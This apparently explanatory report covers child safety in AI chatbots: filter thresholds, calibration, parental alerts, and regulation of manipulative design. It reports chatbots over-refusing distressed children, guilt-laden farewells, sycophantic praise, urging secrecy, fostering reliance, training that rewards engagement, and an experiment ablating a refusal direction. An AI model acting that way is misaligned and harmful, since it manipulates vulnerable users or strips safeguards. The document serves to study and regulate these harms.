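**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **d**) **d**

Explicit refusals fell to at most 0.7% in both models, while removing a random direction of the same size had little effect. But on a set of Reddit posts that included many the models had originally refused, faulty replies rose from 45% to 71% in Phi-4-mini and from 48% to 72% in Llama. The models also became less likely to mention suicide or self-harm.

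In a further experiment, the researchers restored part of the refusal pattern while Phi-4-mini was following the protocol. The model refused more often, but under 4% of its replies were faulty. The protocol must therefore improve what the model says when it doesn't refuse, as well as suppressing refusals.

This study gives better evidence of why models fail than CR4T or PsychoSafe, but the researchers could only alter two small models and didn't select posts by age. The protocol also calls for some of the behaviour that the judge rewards, which may exaggerate the protocol's benefit.

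### When a firm refusal is right

The case against refusal is strongest when a child discloses distress and much weaker when a child asks for a suicide method or tries to start a sexual scene. Cha and colleagues excluded users who were trying to defeat the safeguards and replies that were blatantly harmful, so their findings provide little evidence about the most serious requests. The practitioners in their study were alarmed when chatbots did supply dangerous information. Some noted that a child could find it with a search engine, but a chatbot can shorten the search and tailor the answer.

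Even a partial answer to a request for prohibited content is risky, because a user can ask for several harmless-looking pieces and combine them. Any rule that depends on judging how much detail is safe will sometimes fail. A firm rule is also easier to test, because an auditor can count violations without debating each one. This is presumably why OpenAI's rules include an outright ban on sexual content involving minors, which CDO Magazine describes as longstanding.

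The partial-answer policy developed by OpenAI researchers still requires the model to decline politely when a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Goel and colleagues likewise accept that requests for self-harm instructions may call for firm boundaries, but they would have the chatbot refuse only the instructions and still respond to the person's distress.

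Operators can resolve much of the disagreement by distinguishing between refusing a request and refusing to engage with the child. A chatbot can refuse to give any details of a harmful method and still ask whether the child is safe. It can end a sexual role-play and, if the child reveals that an adult has been making similar requests, explain how to get help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes this approach by adjusting a model's internal activity as it writes, so that the model still refuses but gives a more explanatory and constructive response.

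The distinction is harder to maintain when the filter is a separate program that blocks the reply and shows a fixed message written by the operator. For self-harm, that message should at least acknowledge the child and include a crisis referral, since the child may not write again.

### Bringing in another person

A crisis referral with only a phone number may leave the child's disclosure unanswered. Goel and colleagues counted replies that only referred the user elsewhere as a form of refusal. Some sources of help in their study were faulty, which suggests that a model shouldn't compose referrals from memory. An operator can instead insert them from a list that people keep up to date. OpenAI works with a company called ThroughLine to show helplines for the user's location.

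OpenAI's guide recommends sending ambiguous texts to human reviewers, who can handle cases that a classifier can't settle. Human review works well for correcting a policy or investigating an account. But a reviewer who opens a conversation hours later can't help a child who was in danger when she wrote, so the chatbot has to respond well by itself.

Parents can sometimes act faster. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says that parents who link their account to their teenager's can receive an alert if the system detects signs of possible self-harm. The teenager has to agree to the link, which respects their privacy but leaves out families where the child refuses. Cha and colleagues raise the more serious problem that the guardian who gets the alert may be the person harming the child. They mention OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, which lets users nominate an adult for the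 system to notify. The same design could let a child name an aunt or a teacher, as long as the operator doesn't also alert the parent automatically.

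## How the threshold for blocking is chosen

An operator that lowers its threshold catches more prohibited content but also interrupts more innocent conversations. The right threshold depends on how rare prohibited messages are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Recall, false-positive rate, precision and base rate

Suppose people check a set of messages by hand and compare their judgements with the filter's. Each message then falls into one of four groups. *True positives* (TP) are prohibited messages that the filter blocked, and *false negatives* (FN) are prohibited messages that it missed. *False positives* (FP) are acceptable messages that it wrongly blocked, and *true negatives* (TN) are acceptable messages that it let through. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

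- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

*Precision* is the share of blocked messages that were truly prohibited. The *base rate* is the share of all messages that are truly prohibited, so it depends on what people send and not on the filter. Precision depends on both. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

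precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

All of these figures are only as reliable as the human judgements they are based on. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated replies to users in distress agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. If experts disagree that often about what counts as a bad reply, a difference of one or two percentage points in recall may mean very little.

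### An example with one million messages

Suppose users send 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are truly prohibited, so the base rate is 0.1%. The operator can choose between two thresholds for the same classifier. The low threshold has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The high threshold has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
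| Prohibited messages blocked | 950 | 800 |
| Prohibited messages missed | 50 | 200 |
| Acceptable messages blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
| All messages blocked | 10,940 | 1,799 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 44% |

With the low threshold, the filter wrongly blocks only 1% of acceptable messages, but more than nine out of ten blocked messages are acceptable because there are 999 acceptable messages for every prohibited one. Raising the threshold prevents 8,991 wrongful blocks but lets through 150 more prohibited messages.

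A company could accurately report four different *block rates* for this filter. With the low threshold, the filter blocks 95% of prohibited messages and 1.09% of all messages. With the high threshold, the figures are 80% and 0.18%. Changes in the share of all messages blocked are especially hard to interpret, because a rise may mean that the operator lowered the threshold or that users are sending more prohibited messages.

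Test results can also overstate precision, because test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of prohibited material than ordinary traffic. If half the messages in a test were prohibited, the low threshold would have a precision of 99%, compared with 8.7% in the example.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran a test of this balanced kind on about 1,400 texts from seven existing safety tests. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless texts, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. GPT-4.1-mini did better, wrongly flagging 5.7% of harmless texts and missing 25% of harmful ones. But at those rates, on the million messages in the example, it would flag about 57,000 acceptable messages and catch 751 prohibited ones, a precision of 1.3%. Its precision would probably be higher in practice, because some of the harmless texts in Hu's test came from a set designed to look dangerous. These are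 also small or older models, so the results are a better guide to how classifiers differ than to how well today's best ones work.

### Weighing a miss against a wrongful block

An operator can choose between thresholds by estimating how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let C_FP be the cost of wrongly blocking an acceptable message and C_FN the cost of letting a prohibited one through. Suppose a message has a probability *p* of being prohibited. If the filter blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, since blocking is a mistake only if the message is acceptable. If the filter lets it through, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

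(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a prohibited message does 50 times as much harm as wrongly blocking an acceptable one, the threshold is a 1/51 probability, or about 2%, that the message is prohibited. The filter should therefore block even messages that are very probably acceptable, because letting through the few prohibited ones among them would do more harm than blocking them all.

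In the example, the low threshold blocks 9,141 messages that the high one allows, and 150 of them, or 1.6%, are prohibited. Because that share is slightly below 2%, an operator who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a wrongful block should prefer the high threshold, though one between the two might be better still. Counting each wrongful block as 1 and each miss as 50 gives the same result, with a total of 12,490 for the low threshold and 10,999 for the high one. The low threshold becomes the better choice once a miss is considered about 60 times as bad as a wrongful block.

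Nobody has measured how much worse a miss is than a wrongful block, and the harms are hard to compare. A wrongful block might be a small annoyance during homework, or it might turn away a distressed child who had asked for help. An operator who aims for 95% recall instead of naming a ratio is still making a judgement about these harms. In the example, choosing the low threshold over the high one only makes sense if a miss is at least 60 times as bad as a wrongful block.

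Wrongful blocks and misses also affect the operator and the child differently. Wrongly blocked users complain or leave, so the operator notices quickly. The harm from a miss falls mainly on the child and family, and the operator may never hear about it. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to set the threshold too high. One argument for fines and lawsuits is that they make misses more expensive for the operator.

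### When a score of 2% doesn't mean 2%

The cost rule works only if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that its scores match how often the texts are actually prohibited. Among all the messages it scores at 2%, for example, about 2% should be prohibited. Many classifiers aren't calibrated. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident, meaning that they were right less often than their scores implied.

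Operators can correct this with *temperature scaling*, which uses labelled examples to find a single number, the temperature *T*, that pulls extreme scores back towards the middle. It works on the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*):

new odds = (old odds)^(1/*T*)

For example, if *T* is 3, a score of 0.1% becomes about 9%. An operator with a 2% threshold would let that message through before the correction and block it afterwards. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error of the models Hu tested by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It doesn't change how texts rank against each other, so it cannot make a classifier better at separating prohibited texts from acceptable ones. Good average calibration also doesn't ensure that a model catches harmful texts. Among the five models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but missed the most harmful texts.

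The right threshold also depends on the base rate, meaning how common prohibited texts are. Suppose an operator calibrates a classifier on a test set in which half the texts are prohibited, then uses it on traffic in which only 0.1% are. If the texts are otherwise similar, the odds that a message is prohibited are 999 times lower than its score implies, so a message that scores 95% has only about a 1.9% chance of being prohibited. To block at a true probability of 2%, the operator would need to set the threshold at a score of about 95%. A threshold that looks very high may therefore be cautious, and outsiders can't judge a published threshold without knowing how the operator calibrated the classifier.

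Calibration can also fail for a particular group of users while looking perfect overall. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 messages a score of 2%. Adults sent 900 of them, of which 9 are prohibited, and teenagers sent the other 100, of which 11 are prohibited. An operator who checks only the overall rate will find 20 prohibited messages in 1,000, which matches the 2% score, even though the rate is 1% for adults and 11% for teenagers.

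This could easily happen with teenage language. Teenagers exaggerate ("I'm dead" usually means something is funny), and their slang changes quickly. A classifier trained on older or more formal writing may score a joke too high and a new euphemism for self-harm too low. It may also misread ordinary expressions in a dialect that was rare in its training data. None of the seven tests Hu combined focuses on how teenagers write, so good results on them are weak evidence that a classifier scores teenagers' messages accurately. Goel and colleagues cite simulated crises in which models missed indirect or culturally specific signs of suicide risk.

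Other languages raise the same problem. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 extended Meta's safety classifier to languages including French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Many languages that children speak at home are not on that list. Even for a supported language, an operator cannot assume that a score of 2% means the same as it does in English. To check, it would have to collect labelled examples in each language, ideally messages written by young people. Finding enough examples may take a long time for rare languages and rare harms.

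### Different thresholds for different harms and ages

The threshold should vary by subject, because mistakes do more harm in some subjects than in others. Missing a reply that encourages suicide could contribute to a death, which justifies a very low threshold. A single excessive compliment does little harm. If missing one is only twice as bad as wrongly blocking a reply, the threshold is 1/3. The harm from a wrongful block also varies. Blocking a question about contraception may leave a teenager without information she needs, while blocking an innocent scene in a romantic role-play mostly spoils a story.

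The harm from a miss or a wrongful block also depends on the user's age. A sexual reply is likely to harm a nine-year-old more than an adult, and an adult has more reason to object to a wrongful block. When the operator does not know the user's age, it can average over the possibilities. Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrongful block for a child but only 10 times as bad for an adult, and there is a 20% chance that the user is a child. A miss is then 18 times as bad on average, which gives a threshold of 5.3%, compared with 2% for a known child and 9.1% for a known adult. OpenAI appears to follow a similar logic. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that ChatGPT's blocking has stronger protections for minors and for people who use it without logging in.

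However, a lower threshold is not the same as a stricter policy. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 4,000 prompts and replies that annotators had sorted into five levels of severity. A strict policy allowed only harmless texts, a moderate one also allowed low-severity texts, and a loose one allowed medium-severity texts too. The performance of several existing classifiers varied widely between policies, even after the researchers tuned the thresholds separately for each one. When Qwen3Guard checked prompts, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one.

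A likely reason is that most classifiers estimate the probability that a text breaks the policy they were trained on, not how severe the text is. A classifier trained to find explicit sex might give a mild kissing scene a score of 5%, meaning that it estimates a 5% chance that the scene is explicit. Lowering the threshold for minors to 5% would catch the scene but also many texts that have nothing to do with romance, so an operator that wants to keep romance from minors needs a classifier trained to find romance.

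Ding and colleagues built a classifier, FlexGuard, that scores severity from 0 to 100. An operator can block at 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one, or choose a threshold using a small set of its own labelled examples. They report that FlexGuard was more accurate than existing classifiers and lost less accuracy when the policy changed. FlexGuard had some advantage because they trained it on the same five severity levels they used in the test. The test has no separate category for self-harm and does not focus on minors.

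### Different thresholds for different responses

The operator should also set the threshold according to what the system will do when a message crosses it. Showing a helpline number to a child who doesn't need it does very little harm, much less than blocking her message. In the cost rule, C_FP becomes the harm done by an unnecessary response, and C_FN becomes the harm that a necessary response would prevent. The figures below are invented for illustration, with the harm of one wrongful block set at 1.

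| Response | Harm if unnecessary | Harm prevented if needed | Respond above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a helpline to the reply | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Block the reply | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Alert a parent | 10 | 50 | 17% |

Referral to a helpline has the lowest threshold, even though it prevents less harm than a block, because an unnecessary referral does so little harm. But a child who sees the same number after every sad message may stop noticing it, so unnecessary referrals probably do more harm when they are repeated.

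Because a mistaken alert to a parent can do real damage, OpenAI has a small team of trained people review a possible case before anyone contacts a parent, according to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025). The company accepts that some alerts will be false alarms because it considers staying silent worse.

If people check each case, the classifier's own threshold can be low, because a false positive only takes up a reviewer's time and reduces the child's privacy somewhat. But at one minute each, the 10,940 messages above the low threshold in the earlier example would take 182 hours to review, compared with 30 hours for the 1,799 above the high one. An operator with few reviewers may have to raise the threshold for that reason alone, or let cases wait.

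Parental alerts were rare in an outside test of ChatGPT in October 2026. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parents, and none of these accounts produced an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did, and the institute concluded that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on how serious a message is. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported the total. Two alerts in 450 prompts does not measure recall, because one alert can cover many prompts and some prompts may not have called for one.

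OpenAI disputed the findings, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. The company said alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media, which runs the institute, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had received a timely alert. If the accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for longer, the pattern could fit either explanation. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing its criteria for alerts and the typical delay.

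### What OpenAI has published

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Platformer calculated that the first figure amounts to about 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million users.

The estimates cover all ages, and OpenAI did not give a separate one for minors. Roughly 100 million minors were reported to use ChatGPT each week in early 2026. At the average rate, about 150,000 of them would show such signs, but the rate for minors could be quite different.

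These figures are base rates for crisis referrals, not for blocking, because a child who says she is suicidal has not sent anything prohibited. At a base rate of 0.05%, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 10,470 of every million messages, and 475 of those would show real signs of risk. It would make about 21 mistaken helpline referrals for every correct one. That may be acceptable when the referral is a line of text at the end of a reply, but it would be intolerable for an automatic call to a parent. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

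The estimates are also uncertain because these messages are rare. If true signs appear in 0.05% of messages and a classifier has 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it will flag 0.14% of messages, almost three times the true share. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on such figures and that its estimates might change significantly. It did not publish the recall or false-positive rate of the system that produced them.

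OpenAI has not updated the estimates in its later posts on the subject. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. At the earlier rate, that would mean at least 1.35 million people a week, but the company didn't say whether the rate had changed. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations involving suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% in difficult internal tests. It gave no starting rate, so if the 50% is relative, the improvement could have been from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

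OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5's replies followed the company's rules in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. These figures measure the model's replies, not the share of harmful messages a filter catches. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong and says the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

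OpenAI has said even less about the thresholds themselves. In August 2025 it acknowledged that ChatGPT had shown some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe the content was. OpenAI said it was "tuning those thresholds" but did not give the old or new values. Lowering a threshold catches more of the content that a classifier underrates, but it also wrongly blocks more content. If the classifier underrates only some kinds of message, such as those in teenage slang, retraining it would fix the cause without blocking more messages of other kinds.

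When it launched ChatGPT for Teens a year later, OpenAI said that it had begun to include tests for under-18s in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. The tests use deliberately challenging cases involving self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. But neither the launch announcement nor the company's earlier posts on these safeguards include thresholds, block rates or false-positive rates. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists other unknowns, including how long alerts take to reach parents and how often the system fails to send one when it should.

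Publishing an exact threshold could help people write messages that score just below it. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the threshold secret, but a much weaker one for withholding recall, precision and false-positive rates, which reveal far less about how to get past a filter. Colorado's draft rules would require operators to disclose a form of precision, the share of their crisis referrals that went to users actually at risk.

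## Detecting manipulative and habit-forming behaviour

A filter that checks one reply at a time would miss praise that becomes a problem only through repetition. For example, if a child tells a chatbot that she got a good mark in history and it replies, "That's brilliant, I'm proud of you," no sensible filter would block the reply. But the praise becomes a problem if the chatbot responds just as warmly to everything she writes for the next six months, including work she hardly tried at.

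Timing changes the effect of a sentence. "I was hoping we could talk more" is a friendly way to start a conversation, but it puts pressure on a child who has just said she is going to bed. Notifications with identical text can also have different purposes. One may remind a child about a language lesson she asked for, while another is sent only because it makes children open the app more often. Only the company's records would show which purpose a notification served.

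The patterns that US laws cover fall into three groups, which call for different checks:

| Kind of pattern | Examples | What to examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | Unpredictable rewards, streaks, notifications | Settings, code and usage logs | Proving why the company added them |
| Statements | Guilt when a child leaves, claims to be human, urging secrecy or withdrawal from family | Each reply, with the messages before it | Fiction, jokes and unsafe homes |
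| Tendencies | Excessive praise, simulated romance, fostered reliance | Rates across whole conversations and weeks | No agreed line between warm and excessive |

The Colorado wording below comes from the Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October, so the final rules may differ.

### Rewards, streaks and notifications

Product features are the easiest thing to check, because an inspector can find them without reading a child's conversations. Colorado's law bars operators from giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals with intent to increase engagement. Draft Rule 11.2 counts leaderboards, badges, login streaks, trivia games and prize wheels as rewards, along with features that unlock when a child stays longer or returns more often. The department may consider whether a reward extends use "through variable reinforcement",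 the psychological term for unpredictable rewards, like those from a slot machine, that tend to keep people repeating an action.

An auditor can test for unpredictability with a log of when rewards arrived. Suppose an app gives a badge every five visits on average. If it does so on exactly every fifth visit, the gap never varies. If each visit instead has a probability *p* = 0.2 of earning a badge, the average gap is still five visits, but its standard deviation is

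√(1 − *p*) / *p* = √0.8 / 0.2 ≈ 4.5 visits

Colorado's draft rule lists login streaks as a type of reward, but the statute covers only rewards given at unpredictable intervals. A child knows exactly when a streak counter will go up, so an operator could argue that a regular streak is lawful however strongly it draws the child back.

Intent is harder to prove than irregular timing. The best evidence would probably be the operator's own experiments, such as records that it compared two versions of a feature and kept the one that produced longer sessions. Colorado's attorney general has promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that nobody has defined that phrase.

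California's SB 1119 does not include unpredictable rewards in its final list of prohibited outputs, although the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked for a specific ban, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An operator would still have to act if its risk assessment identified rewards as a foreseeable cause of serious emotional harm. The act is stricter about notifications. A June draft would have stopped them only during specified hours, but the final text, which CalMatters reproduces, requires push notifications to be off by default and lets only a parent turn them on. A regulator could check compliance in minutes with a test account.

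### Guilt, secrecy and claims to be human

Some manipulative statements can be recognised from a single reply and the message before it. California's list includes "discouraging the child from taking breaks or suggesting the child needs to return frequently". Colorado's draft Rule 11.4(A)(1) describes the tactic more precisely, as using "expressions of loneliness, abandonment, guilt, or emotional distress to encourage continued engagement".

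California's clause names an output that operators must try to prevent, while Rule 11.4 lists factors for judging whether an operator's measures against simulated dependence were reasonable. One factor is whether the operator periodically tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors. Besides emotional pressure to stay, the draft says such tests should include safeguards against a chatbot:

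- suggesting that it is human
- claiming to be in a romantic relationship between a minor and an adult
- encouraging a minor to withdraw from trusted adults, or to put the chatbot ahead of real-world support
- encouraging a minor to keep their conversations secret
- presenting itself as the child's main or preferred relationship, or as uniquely able to understand or care for them

Making users feel guilty for leaving is a good candidate for automated testing because testers know it would appear in the chatbot's reply to a goodbye. A script can open teen test accounts, hold an ordinary conversation, say goodbye in various ways and run each reply through a classifier that detects pressure to stay. If none of *n* independent goodbyes produces a manipulative reply, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 200 goodbyes with no manipulative replies, the rate could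 still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean up to 15,000 manipulative replies a day on a service whose young users say goodbye a million times a day.

Claims to be human and requests for secrecy need more context. A detective in a story may say "I'm only human", and a chatbot helping to plan a surprise party may reasonably suggest keeping it secret until Saturday. California's secrecy clause covers only hiding the child's use of the chatbot or getting round parental controls, so it would not apply to the party. Colorado's wording covers keeping the conversations themselves secret, so a classifier would need an exception for innocent surprises.

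Statements that encourage a child to withdraw from family are the hardest to judge. "Your parents will never understand you like I do" is manipulative in almost any setting. But a child whose father hits her may be safer if she doesn't tell him what she has told the chatbot. A policy could allow advice to avoid one dangerous adult if the reply also directs the child to another adult or a helpline, and prohibit advice to rely on the chatbot instead.

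### Praise, romance and reliance over a whole conversation

Excessive praise, simulated romance and fostered reliance can develop without any reply that a filter would block. Operators can look for them by keeping a running average of classifier scores. If *s* is the latest reply's score for romantic content, the average *A* can be updated with

new *A* = 0.1 × *s* + 0.9 × old *A*

As an invented example, suppose the filter blocks single replies that score above 0.5, and the operator also reviews a conversation when its running average, *A*, passes 0.2. A chatbot whose replies all score 0.3 would never trigger the block, but *A*, starting from zero, would pass 0.2 at the eleventh reply. One affectionate reply with the same score in an otherwise neutral conversation would raise *A* to only 0.03. In practice, the operator would have to choose the review threshold by weighing false alarms against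 misses.

California bars praise that is "disproportionate to the context", so an auditor needs to vary the context, for example by submitting a good and a poor version of the same essay. If the chatbot calls 90% of the good essays excellent and 85% of the poor ones, a student can learn almost nothing from its praise. The June draft instead defined a reply as sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences with the main purpose or effect of "optimizing engagement". An auditor would have needed the company's records to apply that test. The final wording is easier to check from transcripts, but a company could train a chatbot to flatter for profit and still comply as long as each compliment seemed to fit the context.

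Auditors can find some evidence of reliance by measuring how often a chatbot mentions a friend, relative or other person who might help when a child says she is lonely, and whether that share falls over several weeks. Time spent is a poor substitute for this measure, because a teenager who writes fantasy stories with a chatbot for two hours may be happy to stop, while one who uses it for ten minutes a night may feel unable to sleep without it.

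Colorado's draft treats reliance partly as a matter of design. To decide whether certain products qualify for exemptions, the department would ask whether they include features meant to increase emotional intensity across sessions, or "reinforcement loops" that bring users back for reassurance. The California committee cites researchers from Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London who describe a related loop, in which a chatbot endorses a vulnerable user's beliefs, the user repeats them with more conviction, and the chatbot adapts to the new messages. The researchers call the result an "echo chamber of one". Each reply in the loop can look reasonable as an answer to the message before it.

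An operator that looks for such loops could limit the intrusion on a child's privacy by storing only counts and scores, such as the weekly share of replies that mention other people, and deleting the text used to calculate them.

### What benchmarks have found

*DarkBench* (Kran et al., 2025) is one of two public tests that measure how often general-purpose models produce manipulative or habit-forming behaviour. Its 660 prompts test for six categories of behaviour, including sycophancy, models presenting themselves as human-like, and "user retention", which covers attempts to make the user feel they have a friend. Other AI models judged the replies of 14 models and found a manipulative pattern in 48% of them on average. Sycophancy was the rarest category, at 13%, while one Llama 3 model showed the user-retention pattern in 97% of the relevant replies.

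*INTIMA*, by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) of the AI company Hugging Face, tests AI models with 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours that appear in users' accounts of AI companionship. It sorts replies into those that reinforce companionship, maintain boundaries or do neither. All four models tested, from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries.

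The results describe models from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings are out of date. Like a filter that checks one reply at a time, both tests judge a single answer to a prompt, so they can show that a model tends to act like a friend but not how it treats a child who returns every night. Some prompts also invite the behaviour, and a friendly answer to someone who asks for a friend is weaker evidence of manipulation than an unprompted plea for the user to stay.

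### Evidence about engagement

The best evidence that manipulative replies keep people talking comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. Roughly four in ten of the apps' replies used one of six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss by leaving.

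In controlled chats with 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low baseline, since most people send little after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra messages. Participants also felt more manipulated, and some tactics made them more inclined to abandon the app.

That result weakens the common defence that people stay in long sessions because they like the product. It also gives companies a commercial reason to avoid the crudest tactics. But the experiments involved adults in short conversations with a chatbot they had no attachment to. A 13-year-old might react more strongly to the same tactics from a companion chatbot she has used for months, or she might have learned to ignore them.

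Flattery also seems to increase use. According to the California committee, people who talked to a sycophantic model in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues at Stanford trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers concluded that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement".

### Evidence about harm

Longer chats are not harmful in themselves, so evidence of engagement alone cannot establish harm. The Stanford study comes closest to measuring both. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advice and ran experiments with more than 1,600 people. A single flattering exchange made participants more certain that they had been right and less willing to repair a conflict. This is a real effect on judgement, but the researchers measured it immediately after the conversation, so the results do not show whether a year of flattery damages a teenager's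 friendships.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, is the largest experiment on emotional dependence on chatbots. It randomly assigned 981 adults to use a chatbot for four weeks by text or in one of two voice styles, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonelier people may have chosen to talk more, and the study can't show that a daily time limit would have helped them.

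OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the same share it reported for suicidal planning in that post. Both figures cover users of all ages, and the attachment figure depends on OpenAI's own definition, which leaves out milder reliance.

There is much less direct evidence about adolescents. In *"I am here for you"*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 children aged 11 to 15 and their parents two versions of a conversation about an everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot used warm, first-person language and expressed commitment to the child. In the other, it was open about being a machine and more matter-of-fact. The children more often preferred the warm version. Those who did had worse relationships with family and peers than the others, and more stress and anxiety. They rated the warm chatbot as more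 trustworthy and emotionally closer, but found both versions about equally helpful.

The children read transcripts rather than using the chatbots, so the study measured appeal, not dependence. It does suggest that emotional language attracts the children who may be most vulnerable to it. Lawmakers have reasonable grounds for precaution, but no study has yet shown that removing these features from chatbots makes teenagers better off.

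### Time limits

SB 1119 also limits use directly, which doesn't require a classifier. By default, a child may spend at most one hour in a single session and two hours a day on an operator's companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these limits, so they stay in place for any child without a linked parent account, even a 17-year-old. An operator that avoids age checks by treating everyone as a child must also apply the limits to each adult user until it knows that the user is an adult.

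A time limit is easy to audit and works equally well in any language. A limit of two hours a day would greatly reduce use by the heaviest users, including children who reportedly spend five hours a day with an AI companion. But it would still allow 730 hours a year, enough for a close attachment to form, and would not restrict what the chatbot says during those hours.

Children can also get round the daily limit by moving to another company's chatbot, because the limit applies to each operator separately. A two-minute break might reset the one-hour limit, because SB 1119 does not specify how long a pause must be before a new session begins. Colorado's draft addresses this problem in its disclosure rules, under which an interaction can continue through temporary pauses and across different chats or chatbot characters.

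The clause on time limits makes no exception for a child in crisis. If a child discloses suicidal thoughts just before reaching the limit, a system that locks her out would leave her without help. The act's separate crisis protocol still requires a timely referral, and a careful operator would let the chatbot finish responding and keep the helpline available after time runs out.

### Break reminders

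SB 243 requires a reminder at least every three hours telling known minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. SB 1119 replaces it with "usage reminders" at no fixed interval and a periodic notice that the child is talking to an AI. The three-hour interval would make little sense under the new defaults, because a child would reach the one-hour limit first. China requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, whatever the user's age.

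Many users may not need reminders that a chatbot isn't human. The California committee quotes Fraser and colleagues, who studied artificial intimacy and found emerging evidence that users often know they are talking to a machine and still find the conversation emotionally meaningful. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has argued that design features convey a misleading "humanness" despite reminders in the product. A reminder may help a young child who thinks the chatbot is a person, but it probably won't do much for a 16-year-old who knows what it is and likes talking to it.

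A reminder to take a break at least addresses the behaviour itself, but its effect depends on whether the chatbot then urges the user to stay. If the chatbot's next reply after a reminder is "Don't go yet", the operator has complied with one rule and broken another. A simple test is to trigger the reminder on many test accounts, send a message from each saying that the user is leaving, and check the reply. Operators could also measure whether the reminder shortens sessions by comparing children who see it with a randomly chosen group who see it later.

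### Changing what developers train the model to maximise

A filter removes manipulative replies after a model has produced them. Developers could instead stop rewarding the model for them during training. Suppose each practice reply earns

*training score* = *q* + *w* × *e*

where *q* is its quality, *e* is how much it is likely to prolong use, and *w* is the weight that the developer gives to prolonging use. When a user says goodnight, a simple "Sleep well" might have a *q* of 0.8 and an *e* of 0.1. "Wait, there's something I never told you" might have a *q* of 0.7 and an *e* of 0.6. With *w* at zero, the simple reply wins. Once *w* exceeds 0.2, the manipulative one scores higher, and the model learns to use it even if nobody at the company ever asked for guilt or suspense.

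Setting *w* to zero would not be enough if *q* comes from users' own ratings, because people tend to rate flattery highly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Developers can reduce the problem by asking trained raters to judge the advice separately from how pleasant it is, or by penalising praise that doesn't depend on the quality of the user's work.

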